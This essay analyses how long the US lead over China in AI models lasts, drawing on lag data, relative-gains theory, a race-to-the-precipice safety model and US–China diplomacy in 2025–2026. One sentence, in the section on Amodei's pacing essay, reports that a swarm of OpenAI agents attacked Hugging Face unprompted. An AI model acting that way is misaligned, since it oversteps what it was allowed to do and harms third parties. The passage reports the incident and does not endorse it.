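A country's lead lasts longer than a company's partly because several of its companies are competing for first place, so the country rarely loses its lead when one of them falls behind. In early 2025, however, the US lead depended on OpenAI. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January, scored higher than any model from a US company other than OpenAI. Without OpenAI, China would have led for five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

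Computing power may be a deeper reason. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. If the lag grows by two and a half months each time a follower's relative computing power halves, a sevenfold shortage would produce a lag of about seven months, the same as China's average on the ECI. The match is partly luck, since 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at about 16, which would imply a lag of ten months. National totals also include chips used to serve customers and leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Still, a stable ratio would explain why the lag has not closed even though Chinese developers keep matching individual US models.

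### A steady lead in which every advance is copied

Suppose a leading country releases a better model every two months, and a following country matches each one seven months later. The letters stand for levels of capability, with A the lowest.

| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's best | A | B | C | D | D | E | E | F | F | G | G |
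| Follower's best | – | – | – | – | A | A | B | B | C | C | D |

Each model leads for two months before the same country replaces it with a better one. No other country matches a model until seven months after its release. The leading country therefore never loses its lead, and from month 7 it is always three or four levels of capability ahead.

In the timeline, the leader's advantage from reaching level A first lasts seven months, but comparing the two rows in any month shows that the follower isn't catching up overall. Qian notes that tests over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people keep describing China as catching up, and she explains this mainly by anxiety about losing the race. The timeline suggests that people also say this because each Chinese release that matches a famous US model has caught up with that model, even if the leader has since moved ahead.

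The real record looks much like the table, but the lag is less regular. When Kimi K2.5 passed OpenAI's o3 in January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release, five newer US models had already taken first place, one after another.

The leader keeps its seven-month lead only by continuing to improve. If it stopped at G in month 12, the follower would catch up in month 19. A lead measured in months is therefore an estimate of how long the lead would last if the leader stopped improving, provided the follower could keep up its pace without new US models to learn from.

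### When a lead begins

These tenures and lags all run from release dates, but a company may have a model for months before anyone else can use it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after releasing o1, and released it on 16 April 2025. Counted from the announcement, o1's lead shrinks from 98 days to three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored two points lower than o3, would never have led at all. (The o3 that OpenAI released may not have been identical to the one it announced.)

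Epoch AI's tenure data leave out Claude Mythos Preview, which had no ECI score. Anthropic's staff had a version of it by 24 February 2026. Outsiders without special access had to wait for a comparable model. The first could be GPT-5.5 on 23 April, which made a similar jump in hacking, or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

The evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2 is better. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that an internal system called Model 3 finished training in August or September 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

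| Model | Earliest evidence that the developer had it | Release to outsiders | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | December 2024, announcement | April 2025 | 3.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026, use by staff | April to June 2026, comparable models | 2 to 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | August or September 2026, end of training | November 2026 | 1.3 to 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | December 2024, use in improving V3 | January 2025 | about 1 |

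These delays are not strictly comparable, because a company can announce a model before finishing it or finish one long before outsiders hear of it. But they put ChinaTalk's two-month correction for the United States well within the plausible range.

The last row is a reminder that Chinese developers hold models back too, so the correction needs both sides:

lag in possession = lag in release + leader's delay − follower's delay

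Adjusting the average lag of seven months for a US release delay of two and a half months and a Chinese delay of one month gives a lag of 8.5 months. If Chinese companies release at once, as Lambert thinks Z.ai nearly does, the lag is 9.5 months. Only a difference in delays changes the lag, so if both sides waited two months, every release would come later but the lag would stay at seven months. Likewise, if all US companies waited equally long, models would still hold the lead for seven weeks.

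Nobody outside the companies can narrow this range much, partly because companies may withhold evidence to protect their leads. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors move faster.

### What a company does with a model it hasn't released

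Delays in release matter more because Anthropic uses its models to build the next ones before releasing them. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Leaving out the newest internal models lowers the estimate to about 1.7, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the much smaller rise in scores suggests that this figure is a poor measure of overall progress.

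If Chinese developers went through the same acceleration seven months later, the lag would stay at seven months, but the score gap would nearly double in the meantime. If they lacked the chips to run so many AI researchers, the lag would grow too. Released models show only a hint of faster progress so far. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record and more than the earlier trend predicted, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

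The Indian Express reports that a newer system, Model 4, finished training in September or October. It was still internal when Fable 5.2 came out. thezvi considers the two fairly close in ability, so Anthropic's best internal model may have been only slightly ahead of its public one that month. However, the version of Model 3 that METR tested was better than the released version at AI research, the skill most likely to extend a lead.

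### Models that only some customers can use

A developer can also limit who gets a model's full abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. A follower's model that matches Fable on ordinary work may still fall well short of what an approved American security company can do with Mythos.

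Restricting access to a model keeps an ability exclusive only until someone else releases a model that has it. In Epoch AI's tests, reported by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Such attacks had previously taken a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It failed to do the same with Chrome, so the American models may have kept part of their advantage. Still, defenders had only a few months in which this kind of attack was out of reach for most people.

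## What relative-gains theory says about short leads

If a state can copy any advantage within months, it has less reason to fear a deal that favours its rival for now. But a lead of a few months leaves the leader little time to spare and gives the follower hope of overtaking, so both may compete harder. Political scientists began modelling the fear of relative gains in the late 1980s, and their models show which assumptions each conclusion requires.

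### Grieco, Powell and Snidal

Joseph Grieco put the pessimistic case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He was answering liberal institutionalists, who thought international institutions could help states work together even though no authority stands above them. Grieco, a realist, replied that without such an authority states can't trust their partners, so a state will give up a profitable agreement if its partner would profit more. He expressed the value of an agreement to a state as

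U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds the difference. If k were zero, the state would care only about its own gain. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies, and higher between old adversaries and for gains that are easy to turn into power.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, assumes that a state accepts an agreement when U is above zero. He applies the formula to a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. With k at 0.7, U is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the first state accepts, although Grieco had written that states turn down deals that favour their partners. Lieshout considers this mismatch a fault, but the formula is arguably an improvement on Grieco's written claim, because real states do sign unequal agreements and the formula predicts a limit to how unequal they can be.

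Lieshout's objection about the status quo is more serious. A state should compare an agreement with what happens if it refuses, which may be much worse than gaining nothing. In his example, a state will join an alliance against a common enemy even if its ally gains far more, because otherwise the enemy would destroy it. The same comparison applies wherever refusing a deal means a costly or dangerous race.

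*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) attributes states' fear of relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. In Powell's model, states care only about their own gains, but a rival that gains more now may be able to use force later. Whether the difference in gains matters therefore depends on the cost of fighting.

Suppose two states share something worth 100 equally, and each would have an even chance of winning a war for all of it. For each unit that one state gains beyond what the other gains, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. With an advantage of 10 units, it can expect 60 from a war, before losses from fighting, compared with the 50 it already has. It would gain from war if those losses were 5, but not if they were 20, in which case its rival can safely ignore the difference in gains.

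*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains that in this account k results from the security environment, so realists who treat it as a fixed preference mistake an effect for a cause. In Powell's (1996) model, the risk of war depends on the mismatch between how states divide benefits and how power is distributed between them. When the mismatch is small, a state would gain too little from war to make up for its losses from fighting.

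Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. When there are only two, one state's relative gain is the other's relative loss. But if a state signs agreements with two different partners, and each agreement gives it 20 and the partner 30, it gains 40 in total while each partner gains 30, even though it got the smaller share of both deals.

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons to care about relative gains. His criticism of Snidal is somewhat persuasive when applied to AI, because if American officials care mainly about China, gains relative to France or South Korea will do little to reassure them.

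### How quick copying makes agreement easier

Suppose an agreement would give the leading state 4 units a year for five years and the follower 6. The extra 2 units a year might be profit from a product that only the follower's companies can make. Over five years the leader gains 20 and the follower 30, so U = 20 − 10k. The leader accepts only if k is below 2.

Now suppose the leader's companies copy the product after six months, and competition wipes out the follower's extra profit. From then on both states gain 4 a year. The leader still gains 20 in total, but the follower now gains only 21, so U = 20 − k. The leader accepts whenever k is below 20, which means it can care up to ten times as much about the difference as before and still sign.

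More generally, if the difference lasts T years, the leader accepts when k is below 10/T. The calculation also works with the roles exchanged, which is closer to the record so far, since Chinese developers have done most of the copying. If China gained 4 a year and the United States 6, and Chinese companies needed seven months to remove the difference, China would accept whenever k was below about 17.

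Powell's reasoning leads to the same result. An advantage of 10 units, accumulated over five years, was enough to make a war costing 5 worthwhile, but an advantage of one unit would not be.

Quick copying should also make bargaining easier. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that a long future helps states enforce an agreement, because a cheat has more to lose, but also makes them hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. Suppose the leader could get an equal split of 5 each by refusing to sign for a while. If the terms last all five years, it can hold out for up to a year and still come out ahead. If quick copying means the split matters only for the first six months, after which both gain 4 a year anyway, the leader loses more than it gains by holding out for more than six weeks.

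Gains that spread to third states favour no single rival. If the follower's extra gain is a method that its developers publish, French, Korean and American developers can use it too. The follower is better off, but W grows no faster than V. Moonshot and Nvidia both built on DeepSeek's published work, so a government that tried to stop DeepSeek from gaining would also have denied its own companies useful research.

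India's long lag suggests that a leaked or published method helps most in countries that already have plenty of chips and experienced engineers, usually the United States and China. If anything, this benefits the leader, but it also means that Snidal's argument about numbers applies less well to AI than the number of countries with access to the papers would suggest.

### Changing the assumptions

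The calculation depends on what happens after the first six months. The table gives the leader's gain and the difference in the follower's favour as totals for the five years.

| Version of the example | Leader's gain | Difference | Leader accepts if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The difference lasts five years | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying ends it after six months | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Nobody copies the advantage, and it doubles every year from month 6 | 20 | 22.6 | 0.9 |
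| From month 6, the follower takes everything | 2 | 46 | 0.04 |
| From month 6, the follower leaves the leader only 1 a year | 6.5 | 37 | 0.2 |
| Secrecy delays copying by a year | 20 | 3 | 6.7 |

A six-month lead that grows by itself therefore makes agreement harder than a five-year lead that does not. If the follower could use those six months to take everything, almost no leader would sign an agreement.

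### Leads that are decisive or reinforce themselves

The case that short leads are calming assumes that a state six months behind can still catch up later. Liberal arguments for cooperation that use the prisoner's dilemma often make a similar assumption. In this game, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In the version in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. Over three rounds, each loses 3 if both cooperate and 15 if both cheat, so continued cooperation seems better. But if one player can eliminate the other in the first round, the game can end before the benefits of cooperation add up.

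The possibility of a decisive lead can matter to a government even if it thinks such a lead is unlikely. Suppose there is a chance p that the follower can use its first six months to take everything, and that otherwise copying ends the difference as before. The leader's expected gain is 20 − 18p, and the expected difference is 1 + 45p. When p is one in six, the expected gain is 17 and the expected difference is 8.5, so the leader accepts only if k is below 2, and the whole benefit of quick copying is lost.

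A short lead could also become decisive gradually if AI speeds up the research that improves AI, because the same number of months would then mean a larger gap in capability. With the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every four months, a follower eight months behind can manage tasks a quarter as long as the leader's. If the doubling time fell to one month and the follower stayed eight months behind, its tasks would be 1/256 as long.

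No AI lead has worked like this so far. Even in hacking, an open Chinese model could do some of the same work as Claude Mythos Preview within four months. That is evidence against a decisive lead at present levels of ability, but only weak evidence about much more capable systems. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, says in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that the effect of artificial general intelligence on war depends on the time frame and the uses one has in mind. Neither is settled, so governments with the same evidence can reasonably reach very different values of p.

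### Close rivals and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which being first is decisive. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

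If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It prefers to stay behind as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is higher). With enmity at its maximum of 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance. Halving the enmity removes the danger at a lead of 0.5 but lowers it only to 80% at a lead of 0.1.

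The model measures these leads in units of capability, which can be converted to months. One unit is what a team gains by dropping every precaution. If full precautions would delay the leading developer by two months, a seven-month lead is 3.5 units, and the leader can be completely safe. If they would delay it by fourteen months, the same lead is only 0.5 units. In this model, a lead is short when it is less than the time a developer could save by dropping every precaution.

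The model also has an uncomfortable result about information. The table gives the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ is 2, a value at which differences in capability matter more than precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
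| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because no team knows that a rival is close behind. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were roughly in this position, since nobody knew which approach would work. Benchmarks and government tests have since moved developers towards the last column, although they still can't fully judge their rivals' capabilities because some models are unreleased. The model leaves out the opposite danger, that a government cuts corners because it wrongly believes its rival is close.

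In the race model, the race ends with the first powerful AI, so no one can copy the winner later. If capabilities arrive in steps and rivals match each one within months, the race may have no end and the leader has less reason to take risks. The model is very simple in other ways too, since every team has the same enmity towards every other and only the winner's precautions matter.

The model also leaves open the possibility that close rivals can agree. The more dangerous the race, the worse the alternative to an agreement, which is Lieshout's point about the status quo. Close competition therefore makes a deal more valuable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and agreements to keep precautions higher than the race would allow. Whether states can keep such a deal is a separate problem.

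### Promises that a stronger rival might break

James Fearon and Robert Powell trace many costly conflicts to commitment problems, in which both sides would prefer a deal but one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) finds that theories of revolutions, civil wars and international conflict share a mechanism in which a large, rapid shift in power can lead to conflict even when neither side is mistaken about the other's strength.

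Suppose a leader and a follower divide 100 units in each of two years, and the winner of a war in the first year would take all the units in both. The leader has a 70% chance of winning and would lose 10 units by fighting, so war is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 units to it. To avoid war, the follower can offer no more than 100 units in the first year. In the second year, it will offer only what the leader could then get by fighting.

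If the leader's chance of winning has fallen to 50% by then, the leader can count on another 40 units, for a total of 140, and prefers peace. If its chance has fallen to 20%, the leader can count on only 10 more units, for a total of 110, and fights now. The follower would promise more, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

In the earlier example, this is the case in which the follower leaves the leader only 1 unit a year once it has caught up. The calming case assumes that both sides honour the agreement for five years. Copying removes the difference in gains, but it may also remove the leader's power to insist on its share.

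A short lead does not necessarily mean that power is shifting rapidly. If one country stays seven months ahead year after year, as the United States roughly has, the balance of power changes little from one year to the next, at least while the pace of progress is steady. The commitment problem arises when officials expect a sudden reversal, or expect the leader to pull so far ahead that it no longer needs to bargain.

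Preparing for that possibility can make matters worse. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) describes a feedback loop between states that are unsure whether others want their territory. Each state arms to deter the other, but the cost makes peace less valuable to it, which gives its rival a new reason to worry. Heavy spending on an AI race could have the same effect, although data centres, unlike most missiles, also earn money in peacetime.

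### Secrecy as a response to copying

Developers can lengthen the six-month delay, which the worked example treats as fixed, by publishing less, hiding their models' reasoning or keeping their best models for internal use. The more certain a developer is that rivals will copy whatever it releases, the more reason it has to delay release. If secrecy delays copying by another year, the difference lasts eighteen months and the other state's limit for k falls from 20 to 6.7.

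A company can't sell a model that it keeps to itself, so commercial competition pushes companies to release models early. A government that wanted longer secrecy would have to pay for it or order it, unless the company earned more from using the model internally than from selling it to customers.

In the race model, keeping each team's capability secret from the others never raises the chance of disaster when enmity is at its maximum. But openness can be safer when both enmity and the importance of capability are low. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Secrecy also makes the lag harder to measure, so each side must guess T, the value on which the calming case depends.

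### Copying models and copying weapons

Followers have matched leading models' scores quickly, but military power may take longer to copy. Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate over the past 150 years, despite globalisation and cyber espionage. They point out that Germany quickly built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters such as the F-22, despite foreign investment, trade and large-scale espionage.

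Their explanation is complexity. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of components, and much of the knowledge needed to build it comes from many people's experience and is not in any blueprint. A small impurity in a turbine blade can cause a catastrophic failure. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that China had worked on engines for such aircraft since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on engines in ten years, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

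Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, largely agreed but questioned the comparison. He argued that *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, which made it easier to copy than stealth. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that several of the ship's technologies were new, including steam turbines, which had only recently reached warships. They added that the F-22 also improved on existing technology, since the F-117 was already a stealth aircraft. Their reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of growing complexity from the effects of other differences between a battleship and a jet.

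The Gillis say that most of the criticism came from political scientists, who typically argued that a state with enough political will finds a way. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh were among those who responded, in *Correspondence* (2019). In his interview, Gady objected instead that a follower may not need to copy a weapon if it can build a cheap counter to it, such as an anti-ship missile costing about $1 million against a $13 billion aircraft carrier. Mauro Gilli answered that China was building carriers and fighters of its own, so it evidently did not think missiles were enough.

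Anyone who downloads an open-weight AI model gets a perfect copy without needing the developer's tacit knowledge, which isn't possible with a fighter jet. But a model is only one part of a military system, which also needs sensors, communications, testing and trained people. Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine more than to any single weapon. He thinks military uses may spread quickly because private companies drive the technology, which would limit the advantage of being first. If military uses turn out to be hard to build from commercial AI, the advantage would last longer.

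If the Gillis are right about systems that contain AI, a country seven months behind in models could be many years behind in weapons. The difference in the worked example would then last the full five years, even though copying a model takes months. But the United States could not turn a new model into military force within seven months either, so a brief lead in models alone would frighten its rivals less. Hacking is the main exception, because the model does much of the hacking itself.

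Outsiders also find it hard to tell what a model is for. Kot (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that a technology causes more rivalry when states can't easily distinguish its civilian uses from its military ones. A better coding model, for example, is an ordinary product that can also find flaws in software. A cautious government therefore has reason to treat most commercial gains as military ones, which raises k.

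### When short leads calm rivalry

| Condition | Short leads calm rivalry if | They intensify it if |
|---|---|---|
| What follows a copy | The difference disappears | The rival already has a new advantage |
| What a lead can do | A few months' advantage is worth less than the cost of using force | It could settle the outcome or keep growing |
| Precautions | Skipping them saves less time than the lead | Skipping them saves more time than the lead |
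| Power | It shifts slowly | One side expects a reversal before the other has kept its promises |
| Secrecy | Developers release new models quickly | Developers can profitably hide them |

The AI record so far fits neither column fully. Copying ends each US advantage within months, but the US has kept its overall lead. China's lag has been steady enough that neither side has faced a sudden reversal. On these models, one would expect lasting concern about relative gains but little reason for drastic action, unless officials believe a decisive capability is close.

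The effect of an agreement to slow down on the US advantage depends on what causes the lag. Suppose the leading US developers, seven months and about 8 ECI points ahead, halve their pace. If the lag is simply the time it takes to copy a model, it stays at seven months and the gap shrinks to 4 points, a relative loss for the United States of half its advantage. If the lag comes from a shortage of chips and both countries slow down equally, the lag grows to fourteen months and the gap stays at 8 points, so the United States keeps its advantage.

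## How governments and companies have reacted to narrow gaps

In theory, a narrow gap can push rivals towards a deal or a faster race. Four episodes since January 2025 show how the United States and China have reacted. American officials and companies mostly looked for ways to stay ahead. The two governments also reached two limited understandings on AI, both in autumn 2026, after new US models had begun to widen the gap again.

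| Episode | Gap at the time | Cooperation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 1 month on the ECI | – | US licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, from April 2025 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 months on the ECI | – | US accusation that Moonshot had distilled Claude |
| Pacing essay and Washington summit, September 2026 | 5 points on the ECI (1 September) | A channel for AI safety | US advisory on Chinese distillation |
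| Chip rule and Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | 12 to 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index (versions 5.0 and 5.0.1) | An understanding on military decisions | US limits on computing abroad, Chinese threat of countermeasures |

Nobody had the first two figures when R1 and K3 came out. Epoch AI launched its index nine months after R1's release and scored K3 only after Moonshot had announced the model. Politicians and companies were instead reacting to leaderboards, prices and news reports.

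### R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's R1 seems to have strengthened existing opinions more than it changed them. Two weeks before its release, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the incoming Trump administration could establish a "historic advantage" in AI. After the release, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had made export controls even more important than they had been a week earlier (quoted in ChinaTalk's interview with him). He said the change was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to build models at or near the frontier.

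The idea of a race also predates R1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden-era chip controls partly to a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would dominate permanently. People who hold that belief will want a longer lead whether the current one is one month or twelve.

US policy after R1 was less consistent than the rhetoric, and the shortest lag on record did not lead to steadily tighter export controls. In April 2025 the government began to require licences to export the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, but in July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant them.

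The reaction to Kimi K3 was stronger than its lag on the ECI would suggest. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the US lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. That roughly fits K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index but not its lag on the ECI. (Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had just announced a strong model of its own.)

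David Sacks used K3 to argue that the United States could not afford to slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. Michael Kratsios instead accused Moonshot, which developed K3, of distilling Claude. They differed over how far K3 was a real achievement, but both drew conclusions about how to protect the American lead.

Chow found US policymakers debating how tightly to control access to US models, whether to restrict open-weight Chinese models at home, and how to spread American AI abroad, but not whether to seek an agreement with China.

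The alarm was based partly on a ranking that soon changed. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Moonshot's K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, after new releases from four American companies. Moonshot had also paused new subscriptions less than two days after K3's launch because it was running short of computing capacity.

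### Amodei's argument for a long lead

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers slow down, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He used "pacing" to mean that companies continue training but take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He wanted evaluators working inside each company first, then coordination among democracies, and finally with authoritarian governments.

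His argument about China has four steps:

1. Extra time would make AI safer. Amodei thinks that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.
2. Democracies can take only as much time as their lead allows before Chinese projects overtake them.
3. A Chinese lead would be dangerous. In the passage quoted by Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei says Chinese projects would run risks that US companies are working to prevent. Even if they avoided an accident, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.
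4. Democracies should therefore keep their lead as large as possible. Amodei asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of foreign data centres. He also wanted stronger protection against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The second step can be put as a small calculation. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its normal pace, while the follower keeps going at full speed. After t months the leader has made only ft months' worth of progress, so the follower draws level when

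t = L + ft, or t = L / (1 − f)

A seven-month lead lasts 14 months if the leader goes at half speed and 28 months if it goes at three-quarters speed. In both cases, the leader can delay its own progress by a total of seven months, the length of its lead, before the follower catches up.

The measured lags would give Amodei's plan less than the year or two he hopes for. The average lag is seven months, and even the highest estimate after correcting for unreleased models is only nine and a half months. The rest of the time would have to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down too.

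If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying US models, a US slowdown would slow them too, so the United States could slow down for longer than this calculation implies.

### Beijing's reply and the safety channel

Amodei's rivals were quicker to agree with him than governments were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry needed to pace the development of frontier AI, but President Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and refused to slow down.

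China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay on slowing AI further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. A commentary in the state newspaper Global Times described an attempt to shut China out of global AI governance (quoted by Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

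As Xiang recognized, the measures that lengthen the lead for coordination among democracies, Amodei's second stage, make China less willing to join the third stage. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought US companies were close to artificial general intelligence.

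Yet less than two weeks after the ministry's statement, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A channel for reporting incidents does not weaken either country's position in the race, so it was probably easier to accept than a limit on development.

China also had its own reasons to talk. That month its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Claude and GPT could make it easier to find and exploit security flaws, according to The Korea Times. The strength of American models may have given Beijing more reason to talk than the narrow gap did.

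### Tighter controls before the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November the US government announced the rule that limits Chinese companies' use of computing abroad. It took effect three days later, on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of Biden-era controls that the government had never enforced, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

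A smuggling scandal explains the timing of the US rule on China's access to AI chips better than a narrowing gap does. The most visible index had just shown Chinese models falling much further behind, although most of that change came from its new method. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a Commerce Department anxious to look tough after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which suggests a dispute within the administration.

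Trump himself seemed less eager. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he spoke against insulting China just before a visit, and suggested that the United States might sell it Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That policy would keep China behind in hardware while letting American companies earn money there.

China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Xi was milder, saying the two sides should manage disagreements they could not yet resolve and keep them from escalating, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The same article quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Beijing was relying on Trump to stop further controls that other parts of his administration wanted.

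The summit produced the second understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the interview where he described the agreement, Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

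At the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that day, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments had agreed to talk about accidents and, at least by Bessent's account, to keep people involved in military decisions, but neither had agreed to build AI more slowly.

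### How the gap looks from China

Chinese experts put the gap in models at less than most tests show. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, said in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, about one generation of models. Only the most favourable independent comparisons show a lag that short. DeepSeek's own estimate in April was a more cautious three to six months.

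The same experts see larger gaps in other areas. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at difficult reasoning and using tools, and that China still lagged in original innovation. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, pointed to gaps in advanced chips and fundamental AI architecture. These admissions fit Beijing's policy of technological self-reliance, so modesty alone does not explain them.

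The state-run China Daily opened its article with Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of a 3% gap and discussed the weaknesses later. American readers often saw the same small percentages. People can use the smallest available number either to celebrate China's progress or to sound the alarm about it.

### Is any lead long enough?

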